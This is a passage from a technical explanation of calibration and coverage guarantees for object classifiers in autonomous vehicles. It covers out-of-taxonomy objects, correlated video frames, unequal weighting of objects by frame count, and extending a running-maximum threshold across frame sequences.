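The bound does not cover objects that fit no leaf class. If delivery robots come to make up 1% of the objects on a street and the taxonomy has no class for them, the root is the only correct label for them. The overall error rate can then reach nearly 6%, even if a 5% bound holds for the known classes.

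### Successive video frames

The threshold calculation assumes that calibration examples are independent, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Suppose 1,000 objects appear in 30 frames each, and the scores for the same object have a correlation of 0.9. By the usual formula for clustered data, the 30,000 frames provide as much information as 30,000/(1 + 29 × 0.9), or about 1,100, independent ones. An engineer who treats all 30,000 as independent would greatly overestimate how stable the threshold is.

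Counting frames also gives more weight to objects that stay in view longer. At ten frames a second, a parked car visible for 20 seconds contributes 200 frames, while a child who runs out between two vans may contribute ten. If 95 objects are like the parked car and five are like the child, the five children account for 0.3% of the frames, so every label for them could be wrong without breaking a 1% bound. Choosing one random frame from each object would give each object equal weight and, if the objects are exchangeable, restore the guarantee for a random frame of a new object.

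A vehicle processes whole sequences of frames, though. If each frame has a 1% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error in 30 frames is 1% if the errors always occur together, 26% if they are independent and up to 30% in the worst case. The circles around predicted positions have the same limitation. The unified-perspective paper also drew a series of them for one turning vehicle, with radii growing from about 1 metre after half a second to 27 metres after six seconds. It calibrated each time step separately, so the 90% rate applies to each step but not to the whole path.

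Habib and Shihab's running maximum could be extended across the frames of a sequence. For each calibration object, the program would record the lowest probability that any exit gave the true class in any frame, then rank these values as before. For at least 95% of new objects, the sets would contain the true class in every frame, by the same argument as for exits but with whole objects as the exchangeable examples. Habib and Shihab's experiments used texts and single photographs, so they don't show how large such sets would be on video. One frame in which a bus hides most of a child could determine that child's value, and many such cases would make every set larger. An engineer could leave out frames in which the detector reports heavy overlap, provided the vehicle also ignores the classifier's labels in those frames.
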